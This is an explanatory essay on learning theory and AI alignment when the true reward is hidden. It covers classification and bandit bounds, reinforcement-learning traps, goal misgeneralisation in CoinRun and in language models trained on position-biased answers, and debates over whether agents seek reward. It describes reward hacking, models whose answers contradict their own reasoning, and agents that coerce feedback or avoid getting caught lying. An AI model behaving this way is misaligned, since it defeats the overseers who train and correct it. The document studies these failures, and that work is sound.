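# Learning when the true reward is hidden from the agent, and what this means for AI alignment

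## What the learner is shown in classification, online learning and reinforcement learning

Machine learning is the study of programs that improve at a task through data or experience, without anyone writing out the full instructions. To prove something about such a program, theorists first fix a protocol, which specifies who acts, what the learner sees and when, and what counts as a good result. Textbooks mostly cover three protocols. In classification, the learner studies a batch of worked examples; in online learning, it makes a series of decisions; and in reinforcement learning, its decisions also change the situation it faces next. All three give the learner its score or enough information to calculate it.

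Some protocols do not show the learner the true reward, which is the quantity that the designers or users want to be high. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act and infers the goal behind the behaviour. In learning from human feedback, it receives people's opinions of its outputs. Hidden rewards matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because much of what people want from these systems is hard to measure. This section describes the standard protocols first, because removing some of what they show the learner produces the hidden-reward settings.

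Suppose an assistant writes short summaries of long reports, and its true reward is whether the summary is accurate. We assume for now that an evaluator, a person who judges the learner's work, compares every summary with its report line by line and never makes a mistake. With this evaluator, the assistant fits all three protocols.

### Classification

A classifier sorts items into categories. For the assistant, the useful item is a pair consisting of a report and a draft summary, and the label is 1 if the draft is accurate and 0 if it is not. The learner has to produce a checking rule that predicts the label of a new pair, so that the assistant can hold back bad drafts. In the framework that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set out, the protocol runs like this:

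1. The environment draws m pairs, independently of one another, from a fixed distribution D. The evaluator labels each pair.
2. The learner receives all m labelled pairs in one batch.
3. The learner computes how often any rule it is considering disagrees with those labels, and outputs a single rule h.
4. New pairs arrive from the same distribution, without labels. The score of h is the probability that it mislabels one of them.

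The distribution D assigns a probability to every pair that could turn up: it reflects which reports clients send and what kinds of mistakes the drafts contain. The loss is the penalty for a single prediction, here 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Writing f(x) for the correct label of pair x, the true error of a rule is its average loss over the distribution:

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

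The learner knows neither D nor f, so it cannot compute L(h). It can compute the training error, which is the fraction of the m examples that h gets wrong. The theory of classification is largely about how well the training error estimates L(h).

A rule's training error can be far below its true error. For example, a rule could memorise the batch, return the stored label for any pair it has seen, and answer "inaccurate" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but if half of all drafts are accurate and exact repeats essentially never occur, its true error would be one half. The standard remedy is to choose a limited class of N candidate rules before seeing any data, then pick one with the lowest training error.

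Suppose the class contains at least one perfect rule. The learner will then always find a rule with zero training error, and the only danger is that it finds a bad one that got lucky. Call a rule bad if its true error exceeds ε. The chance that a given bad rule labels one random example correctly is below 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets through m independent examples without a mistake is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets through is at most N e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the guarantee that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove:

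m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the learner's chosen rule has a true error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 1,000 candidate checking rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives (6.91 + 3.00)/0.05 ≈ 198.1, so 199 labelled summaries are enough. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of N, so a million candidate rules need just 337 examples. It is inversely proportional to ε, so with 1,000 rules, cutting ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it fivefold, to 991.

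The perfect rule is a strong assumption. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives a bound that does not need it. The probability that some rule in the class has a true error at least ε above its training error is at most N e^(−2mε²). Because ε is now squared, the same N, ε and δ require 1,981 examples, about ten times as many as before. The guarantee is also weaker. The learner can be confident that no rule's true error is more than five percentage points above its training error, but the best rule available may still be poor.

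Both bounds are guaranteed only if the new pairs come from the same distribution as the batch. The guarantee no longer applies if that distribution changes after training, including when the use of the classifier changes it.

### Online learning

Online learning drops the fixed distribution altogether. There is no separate training phase; the learner acts, sees something of the result, and acts again. Let the assistant keep its 1,000 checking rules and use them on a stream of drafts, one per round, for T rounds:

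1. The environment fixes the draft for this round and its correct label, by any process whatever, and shows the learner the draft.
2. The learner picks one of the N rules and follows its verdict.
3. The evaluator reveals the correct label.
4. The learner suffers a loss of 1 if the verdict was wrong and 0 if it was right. Since it now knows the label, it can work out the loss of every other rule as well.

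Theorists call this full information. It depends on the evaluator judging every draft, including those that the assistant held back.

Without a distribution there is no true error to aim at, and a sufficiently perverse environment could make any learner look bad. So the yardstick is relative. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single rule that would have been best in hindsight:

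R = Σₜ ℓ(t, Aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓ(t, a),

where ℓ(t, a) is the loss of rule a in round t and Aₜ is the rule the learner picked. Low regret does not mean few mistakes. If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 3,000 drafts out of 10,000, a learner with a regret of 186 errs on 3,186.

In the easy case, the class again contains a perfect rule. If the learner may combine rules instead of following just one, it can take a majority vote among those that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the surviving rules drop out. Starting from 1,000 rules, nine mistakes are enough to leave only the perfect rule, so the learner makes at most nine, however long the stream runs and however the environment chooses the drafts.

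With no perfect rule, this method eventually discards everything. The Hedge algorithm, which Seldin analyses in detail, reduces a rule's weight after a mistake instead of removing it. In each round it picks rule a with probability proportional to e^(−ηL(a)), where L(a) is the rule's total loss so far and η sets how harshly the algorithm punishes errors. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates a sharp form of the guarantee. With η = √(8 ln N / T), the expected regret is at most

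√(T ln N / 2).

For T = 10,000 drafts and N = 1,000 rules, the bound is about 186, or fewer than two extra mistakes per hundred drafts. Here η is about 0.074, so a rule with 31 more mistakes than another has a tenth of its probability. Over a million drafts, the bound rises to about 1,860, or fewer than two extra mistakes per thousand. Average regret goes to zero as the number of drafts grows, without any assumption about where the drafts come from.

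No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Seldin's argument is to let a fair coin decide every loss of every rule. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2, but the best of the N rules in hindsight will have lost less by luck. For large N and T, the difference is about √(T ln N / 2). Regret therefore partly measures the advantage of picking the best of N tries afterwards over having only one try.

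Full information is often unrealistic. Suppose the assistant has K different methods for writing summaries and the evaluator has time to check only the summary that goes out. Nobody finds out whether the other methods would have done better on that report. This is bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine, and it changes what the learner observes:

1. The environment fixes a loss for every method in this round and keeps those losses to itself.
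2. The learner picks one method.
3. The learner suffers that method's loss and sees that number. It never sees the losses of the others.

Unlike with full information, the learner now has to use a method to find out how good it is, and using a poor method lowers accuracy. It therefore has to balance exploration, which is trying methods out, against exploitation, which is using the method that looks best so far. Too little exploration can leave the learner permanently stuck with an inferior method.

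The algorithm EXP3 adapts Hedge to this setting by dividing each observed loss by the probability with which it chose the method, and recording zero for the methods it did not choose. If it uses a method one time in ten and the summary turns out wrong, it records a loss of 10. The other nine times in ten it records zero, so the estimate is right on average. The estimate is also noisy, which loosens the regret bound. Seldin's proof bounds Hedge's regret by √(2T ln K), and the matching proof bounds EXP3's by √(2KT ln K), which is larger by a factor of √K. For ten methods and 10,000 reports, the bounds are about 215 and 679.

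Most of that increase is unavoidable. Suppose all K methods err half the time, except one whose error rate is lower by a margin of about √(K/T). With ten methods and 10,000 reports, the margin is around three percentage points. A learner that spreads its trials evenly tries each method about 1,000 times, which is too few to identify the better one reliably, and each round spent on a worse method adds the margin to the expected number of excess mistakes. The total is of order √(KT). The Tsallis-INF algorithm attains that rate, without the extra logarithm in EXP3's bound. Going from ten options to a thousand multiplies the full-information bound by less than two. Under bandit feedback, the same change multiplies √(KT) by ten, and EXP3's guarantee no longer rules anything out, because √(2KT ln K) then exceeds the 10,000 mistakes possible.

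These figures are for the worst case. If each method has a fixed error rate, the learner can do better by always choosing the method with the lowest plausible error rate, which gives methods it has rarely tried a chance because their estimates are still uncertain. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. It is also larger when the methods are harder to tell apart, because separating two methods whose error rates differ by Δ takes a number of trials proportional to 1/Δ².

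With bandit feedback, the learner still sees its own loss in every round. Online learning theory also includes harder settings, in which the learner observes something related to its chosen action but not how good that action was.

### Reinforcement learning

In the online protocols above, the choice of a method for Monday's report has no effect on Tuesday's report. Reinforcement learning removes that separation. Let the assistant now work through a single report in steps: it can open a chapter, look up a figure in an appendix, write a sentence, or submit. What it opens determines what it knows when it writes. MIT's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of course notes, gives the protocol as a cycle:

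1. The learner observes the current state.
2. The learner chooses an action.
3. The environment returns a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state.
4. The learner observes the new state, adjusts its behaviour if it likes, and the cycle repeats.

The state is the learner's situation at a given step. For the assistant, it consists of the passages opened so far and the current draft. A policy is the rule the learner uses to choose actions from what it has observed, and learning means finding a policy that earns a high total reward over time. The assistant's reward is 1 when it submits an accurate summary and 0 at every other step.

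The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the designer has to include in the state anything the assistant needs to remember.

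The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The learner maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and the choice of γ can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the assistant can skim the introduction and submit as its second action, with a 60% chance of being accurate, or read properly and submit as its tenth, with a 95% chance. At γ = 0.9, skimming is worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 and reading properly is worth 0.9⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 0.37, so the optimal policy is to skim. At γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.59 and 0.87, so the optimal policy is to read properly.

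Delayed rewards create a second difficulty, called credit assignment. When the evaluator rejects a summary, the assistant receives a zero at the end, with no indication that its mistake was failing to open an appendix seven steps earlier. Q-learning, a widely used method, handles this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. As the agent revisits states, a reward therefore changes the estimates for earlier actions, one step further back with each visit.

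The MIT notes illustrate how slow this can be. A robot can step left for a reward of 1, or walk right down a ten-step hallway for a reward of 1,000. All estimates start at zero, and γ is 0.9. After the first walk, only the last position in the hallway has a high value, 1,000. After the second walk, the position before it has 900. At the starting position, the estimate for going right stays at 0 until the tenth walk, when it rises to about 387. Before that, a robot that follows its estimates goes left.

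The learner has to explore here too, and exploring is harder than in a bandit problem because a good outcome may depend on a long sequence of choices. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability, but random actions rarely produce a long sequence of correct choices. If reading the report carefully takes ten correct choices between two options each, choosing at random will succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts.

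A learner that knows the loss of every action in a bandit problem only has to pick the action with the lowest loss. In a Markov decision process, a learner that knows the consequences of every action still has to plan, which means computing which sequence of actions leads to the best total reward.

Guarantees correspondingly require stronger conditions. Q-learning converges to the correct values provided that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces the size of its updates on a suitable schedule. This guarantee fails where a mistake is permanent, because the learner can't go back and try again. *Reinforcement learning* (2024), the 2024 edition of the same MIT notes, distinguishes two ways to judge an algorithm. One counts how many interactions it needs to find a nearly optimal policy and ignores the reward it collects on the way. The other counts the reward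 it earns while it is still learning. Most work uses the first, which is reasonable when learning happens in a simulator or another setting where errors do no harm. Regret belongs with the second, since it includes the loss from every mistake made during learning.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes reinforcement learning as a special case of the interaction between an agent and its user, in which the user specifies a function that returns a number, the reward, at every step. A person has to write that function, or take its place, before any learning starts.

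### The shared assumption

| Setting | Does the learner affect its data? | What feedback does it get? | Who computes the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | No. The batch is complete before learning starts. | Correct labels for all training examples, at once; none afterwards. | The learner computes the training error from the evaluator's labels. This estimates the true error. |
| Online learning | Under full information, no. Under bandit feedback, its choices determine which losses it sees. | After each round, the losses of all options, or only that of the chosen one. | The environment supplies the losses (for the assistant, through the evaluator), and the learner adds up its own. |
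| Reinforcement learning | Yes. Its actions determine both what it sees and which states come next. | After each action, a reward and a new state. The reward may reflect choices made much earlier. | A reward function that the user specified. |

The settings differ in almost everything this table lists, but in all of them the learner gets a usable score. They also rest on the separate assumption that this score is what people want.

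*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) addresses the second assumption. The classification bound of 199 examples is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which relates performance on a sample to expected performance under the same loss and the same distribution. It does not establish that a low loss on that distribution achieves the real aim of the task, and even a learner that has found the best rule in its class may not achieve that aim. The paper gives mathematics as an exception. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, and a sound proof checker decides success, the score and the goal coincide, but few tasks have anything like a proof checker.

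Whether the agent sees its reward is also a modelling choice. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of a mathematical research programme in AI alignment, notes that reinforcement learning theory makes an agent's utility a function of what the agent directly observes. One can easily imagine an agent that cares about something it does not directly observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria, and humans are arguably agents of this kind.

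The summarising assistant satisfies both assumptions only because its evaluator is infallible. The classification theorem holds for any labelling function, including a bad one. If the evaluator instead approved any summary that reads fluently, accurate or not, 199 labels would still be enough, as long as some rule in the class reproduced those approvals exactly. With 95% confidence, the learner would find a rule that matches the evaluator on at least 95% of summaries.

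## The alignment problems that remain when the reward is correct and visible

Even if the infallible evaluator stays, so that the reward signal always equals the true reward, the assistant can still end up doing things that nobody wants. Revealing or recovering the true reward does not fix these failures, so they are the baseline for judging what additional problems hiding the reward causes.

### What the classification and online guarantees leave out

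Suppose the assistant learns its checking rule from 199 labelled pairs, as before, and scanned reports make up 1% of all pairs. About one in seven such batches will contain no scans, and a learner trained on one of them cannot distinguish a rule that handles scans well from one that gets every scan wrong. If the bad rule makes no other mistakes, its true error is 1%, within the guaranteed 5%. If a new client then raises the share of scans to 60%, the rule's error also rises to 60%, even though all the labels were correct and the classification theorem still holds for the old mix of reports.

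A change like this in the inputs is called distribution shift. A larger batch would have included some scans, but no amount of data from the old distribution helps with a kind of report that never occurs in it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that infinitely many functions can match a training set and still differ on other inputs. Which of them a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from its architecture, training algorithm and other design choices.

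Online learning avoids this problem, but its guarantee only limits the total loss. Hedge's bound of about 186 extra mistakes in 10,000 drafts treats a wrong page number the same as a wrong drug dose. If we instead give a dosage error a loss of 10,000, the bound rises to about 1.86 million, because it scales with the largest possible loss. That is enough for 185 dosage errors. Even the majority-vote learner, which makes at most nine mistakes in total, could make a disastrous one first.

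### Traps

In reinforcement learning, a mistake can also remove the chance to do better later. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to time. Her example uses two environments, each with two actions, a and b:

- In the first environment, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes b, it moves to a state that it can never leave, where the reward is 0 forever.
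- The second environment is the same with the actions swapped, so b is the good action and a is fatal.

For the assistant, a and b could be two unlabelled commands, one of which opens the next report while the other erases the archive.

The agent can't observe anything before its first action that would reveal which environment it is in. Let p be the probability that it starts with a. In the second environment, starting with a loses all the reward available over T steps, so the agent's expected regret there is at least pT. In the first environment, starting with b loses all the reward, so its expected regret there is at least (1 − p)T. These lower bounds add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever the value of p. Therefore, no algorithm can have a regret bound that grows more slowly than T in both environments, as a useful bound would have to.

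The reward is fully visible here. After one step, the agent knows which environment it is in, but by then the knowledge may be useless because the first action has lasting effects. Without those effects, the agent could try one action, switch if it got a 0, and lose at most one point.

Prior knowledge helps, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. An agent that is 99% sure of the first environment should choose a, but its expected loss is still 1% of the total reward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a given set of prior beliefs is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). The assistant also can't make a client forget a leaked figure, and the paper notes that many reactions of other agents are irreversible because those agents have memories.

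Kosoy describes two standard ways to avoid the problem. Some theorems assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or stop counting the continuing harm from earlier mistakes. She argues that neither is acceptable for surgery or for controlling a spaceship, unless a simulator can reproduce everything relevant. Algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. An assistant that picks one of ten commands at random 5% of the time will try any given command about once in 200 steps, including the one that erases the archive. Kosoy's own solution is to let the agent ask a mentor to act when the agent is unsure.

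### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also avoid every trap, earn a high reward throughout training, and then competently do the wrong thing in a new environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as the case where an agent keeps its capabilities in a changed environment but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise some other reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and tests this by whether a little extra tuning would get the model to do it. Neither definition requires the model to represent a goal explicitly.

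The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

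The reward function was correct throughout. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the two goals could not be told apart from the training data, and the agent learned the easier one. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A further test suggests that the agent had not quite learned "go to the end" either. Its two networks, a policy that acts and a critic that predicts future reward, were trained together on one correct reward but picked up different proxies. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the policy went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

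The proxy doesn't have to match the reward perfectly. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The agent trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although it could use only half of them.

Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, which produces a high score on a flawed reward signal. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the correct reward it was trained with, so anyone still measuring that reward would notice.

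But a trained policy may not respond to a reward it can see. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained alongside an expert that showed it the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept collecting penalties. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could have switched to exploring.

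In an early language-model example from the same paper, researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns. In each, the model asks for the missing values before it answers. When the researchers then asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

CoinRun now has a close counterpart in language-model training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option questions and always put the right answer at option A. They used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, rewarding correct answers and the required format, then tested them on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got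 31% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After the same training with shuffled answers, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right.

Some of the models could still do the maths. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that the answer was 2, option D, and then selected A. According to a language model judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right result in its reasoning but selected a wrong option on 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put the figure at 19%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but both measures were between near zero and 6% after training with shuffled answers.

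The larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate under the same biased training, and the paper concludes that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible. The models tested are small and older, and a right answer that is always in the same place is an unusually strong coincidence. The experiment shows that a correct reward can teach a language model the wrong rule, though not how often this happens in ordinary training, where the coincidences are weaker but harder to spot.

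The most direct remedy is to train on situations where the proxy and the true reward differ, like the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that selecting training levels where the agent's regret is high helps. For example, an agent that always runs right has high regret on a level with the coin on the left. With this method nobody has to guess the proxy in advance, but computing the regret requires the true reward.

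### The low-stakes argument

If the developers can still measure the true reward after deployment, they can also keep training on whatever the system meets there. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, argues that this would be enough under certain conditions. His argument has three premises:

1. No small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour over a long period does.
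2. The developers keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces.
3. They have a correct reward for those decisions.

When the inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it. By the first premise, the bad period does little harm, so the system still behaves well on average.

The formal version treats deployment as online learning. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and behaves as an aligned system would in every later round. Let ρ be the largest difference a single output can make to Uₜ, and let k be the number of rounds before the system has learned from a decision. The target is a total utility over T rounds within about ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve.

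Take k = 1, and write yₜ for the system's output and yₜ* for the aligned one. Because Uₜ assumes aligned behaviour from the next round on, Uₜ(yₜ) equals Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*). The total shortfall therefore splits into one term per round:

Σₜ [Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)].

This has the same form as regret in online learning. If the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), standard results for gradient descent bound the sum by a term of order ρ√T.

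Suppose the assistant loses 1 unit for each inaccurate summary. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on its shortfall over 10,000 summaries is about 100 if it learns after every summary. If it learns only after every 100, the bound is 10,000, the same as the loss from getting every summary wrong. Over a million summaries, the same delay gives a bound of 100,000, or 10% of the maximum loss.

The first premise fails wherever there are traps. In Kosoy's example, a single action can cause a loss of T, so ρ = T and the bound is T√T, which is more than the agent could lose. Christiano accepts this and offers the low-stakes case as a subproblem, which assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. AISI lists the high-stakes case as an open problem, because online training limits only average regret and single errors can still occur.

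Evidence on the second premise is mixed. Shah and colleagues tested continual learning in a grid world where the agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. With continued training, it eventually learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and because none could grow back, further training could not fix the problem.

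Mishra and colleagues tried to repair their models with 200 more training steps on shuffled answers. By the judge's measure, the mismatch between reasoning and answer in Qwen2.5-3B fell from 66% to under 1%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell only from 43% to 25%, and two of its three training runs still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects. This is weak evidence against Christiano, since his scheme would also retrain on those subjects once they came up. But it suggests that a repair on one kind of input may not carry over to others. No one has proved that the regret bound applies to neural networks, either, because their losses are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold as long as training can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one.

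Hidden rewards remove the third premise, and the repairs depend on it. Moving the coin helped because the game still gave 10 points for reaching it, and shuffling the answers helped because the researchers knew which option was right. With the evaluator who approves any fluent summary, individual summaries can still be unimportant and retraining can still be prompt, but the regret bound now applies to approval. If the policy that earns the most approval gets a fifth of its summaries wrong, an assistant that learns it perfectly will produce about 2,000 inaccurate summaries in 10,000 and 200,000 in a million, and more retraining won't reduce that fraction.

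Christiano does not claim that the third premise holds in practice. The best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years, so he asks only that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned system would, given what is known at the time. He also warns that low stakes do not make the problem harmless, because if people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, thousands of small changes that they cannot judge can make things worse.

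## The ways in which the true reward can be hidden

Christiano's third premise is that the developers have a correct reward for every decision. Somebody has to supply that reward, usually by writing a program that calculates a score or by judging the system's outputs. The training procedure receives only the resulting number, called the reward signal. With the infallible evaluator, the signal always equalled the true reward, so there was no need to distinguish them.

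The reward signal can differ from the true reward even when people design it carefully. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how researchers at Sony trained an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. Rewarding progress around the track was not enough to make the agent win, because it could collect that reward by following a fast opponent without risking a collision. The researchers therefore added a reward for overtaking. They could correct the signal because they could watch the races and see who won.

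### Who lacks the true reward, and how

When a policy is trained to summarize reports, a correct evaluator gives the training algorithm the true reward, but the policy itself usually doesn't receive it. The algorithm doesn't receive it either if the evaluator gives no scores and only provides demonstrations of a person writing summaries. An evaluator who has ten minutes for a 400-page report may not know whether a summary is accurate, though someone with a week could find out. If someone destroys the only copy of the report before anyone has compared it with the summary, nobody can find out.

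The protocol can withhold the true reward in several ways, some far more damaging than others. The evaluator may charge for each check, check only one summary in ten, or report a mistake months later, after a client has relied on it. These make learning slower or more expensive, but the scores the agent receives are correct. If the evaluator checks a random tenth of the summaries, collecting the 199 labels from the classification example takes about 1,990 summaries.

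Corruption is worse because more data may not help. The evaluator who approves any fluent summary always returns a score, but collecting more of those scores increases the learner's confidence in the wrong rule.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) distinguishes two cases in which the agent receives no reward signal. In one, the reward is imperceptible, meaning that the agent could still estimate it by some experiment, possibly one that takes substantial resources. In Kosoy's example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. The reward is hidden even though the robot can see every ball and every bin, because it doesn't know in advance which metal is heavier. It has to weigh some balls to find out whether it has sorted them correctly.

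A reward is unobservable if no action or experiment gives any information about it. Suppose the assistant has to put each summary in folder A or folder B. In one possible world, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0; in another, the rewards are swapped. The screen shows "filed" whichever folder the assistant picks. Since it sees the same thing in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. By the same arithmetic as for Kosoy's trap, its regret over T rounds is therefore at least T/2 in one of them. Unlike in the trap, the assistant gets a fresh choice every round, but it still never learns which folder earns the reward.

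The table applies both questions to the main settings.

| Setting | What does the learner receive? | Who lacks the true reward? | How is it hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | The reward of the option it chose | The learner, but only for the options it did not choose | The protocol shows it for one option per round. |
| Paid reward queries | The reward, whenever it pays | The learner, until it pays | At a price |
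| Inverse reinforcement learning | Another agent's behaviour | The learner; theory usually assumes that the demonstrator knows the reward | Never shown; the learner estimates it from behaviour. |
| Human feedback | Ratings or comparisons of some outputs | The training algorithm, and often the evaluator | Shown only sometimes, and corrupted wherever the evaluator errs |
| Assistance games | The actions of a person working alongside it | The agent; the theory assumes that the person knows the reward | Never shown; the agent estimates it while it works. |
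| Mentor queries | The action that the mentor would take | The agent, and possibly the mentor | Never shown; each query costs the mentor's time. |

In a real system, the true reward can be hidden in several of these ways at once. For example, when an assistant is trained on people's ratings of its summaries, only some summaries are rated, each rating costs money, and some ratings are wrong.

### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

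Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, show why the policy itself usually receives no reward. These methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. In the simplest version, after the policy takes action a in situation s and the evaluator returns a reward r, the training algorithm makes the change

θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the assistant opens an appendix with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a single parameter. At θ = 0, the probability is 50%. The assistant opens the appendix and its summary scores 1. The gradient is 0.5, so with α = 1 the parameter rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to about 62%. If the summary had scored 0, the parameter would have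 stayed at 0.

The reward determines the size of the update, but it is not part of s, the policy's input. Once the developers deploy the model and stop training it, the process no longer involves a reward. Some policies do receive information about the reward as input. The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues studied observed its past rewards, and a programming assistant can often read the tests that will grade its code.

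Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that trained agents generally don't aim at reward, because reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training reinforces the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out that the button affects its training, but that training hasn't given it a reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

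Turner also gives a behavioural test, under which an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task for no reward. The assistant would face this choice if it could either submit nothing and get a reward of 1, or submit an accurate summary and get a 0.

Turner argues that training an agent to get high reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. The CoinRun agents, which learned to run to the right, also support his argument. He also argues that convergence theorems, like the one for Q-learning, don't show that capable agents will seek reward. These theorems require the agent to try every action, and a capable agent in the real world won't try the ones that would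 destroy it or change what it values.

His argument covers policy-gradient training, and he doesn't claim that reward-seeking is impossible. He has since conceded that pretraining on human text can give a language model thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that human feedback may then reinforce those thoughts. This is a large concession because it covers most of the systems people now apply the argument to.

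Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of agents that plan with a learned model of the world, takes a different view in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The agents he describes evaluate a plan with a value function, a learned prediction of how much reward the plan will bring, and consult the reward function itself only after acting. He agrees that an agent's aims can differ from its reward. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned values count against taking it, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people also take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

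But training keeps pulling the value function towards the reward function. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that this process tends to go too far, until the agent exploits errors in the reward function. If human feedback is part of the reward, the agent may learn to force people to give good feedback. Stopping the process early would help, but the agent would then act on half-formed values that may extend badly to new situations. He also thinks a reward based only on visible behaviour cannot separate "don't lie" from "don't get caught lying", since undetected lies go unpunished.

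Turner and Byrnes disagree more about where the mechanism leads than about the mechanism itself. If accurate summaries always score 1 and all others score 0, an assistant that aims for accuracy behaves the same as one that aims for the score, so training cannot favour either. Training on a flawed signal does separate them, because whenever an inaccurate but fluent summary scores 1, the update strengthens whatever produced it. Turner's argument is therefore strongest when the signal is accurate, or when its errors are too rare for the agent to encounter.

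### Agents that value what they perceive and agents that value facts

For some agents, the designer defines the true reward as something the agent perceives. One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which receives its reward as part of its perceptions. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. It cannot run on a real computer, but theorists use it to study what a perfect maximiser of a perceived signal would do.

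An agent that cares about malaria cases it never observes needs a different model. In Kosoy's fuller version of that example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, and a convincing fake letter of thanks would not be a substitute for saving that person. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the problem of describing such agents "value ontology". A designer has to say what the agent's values refer to, if not its observations.

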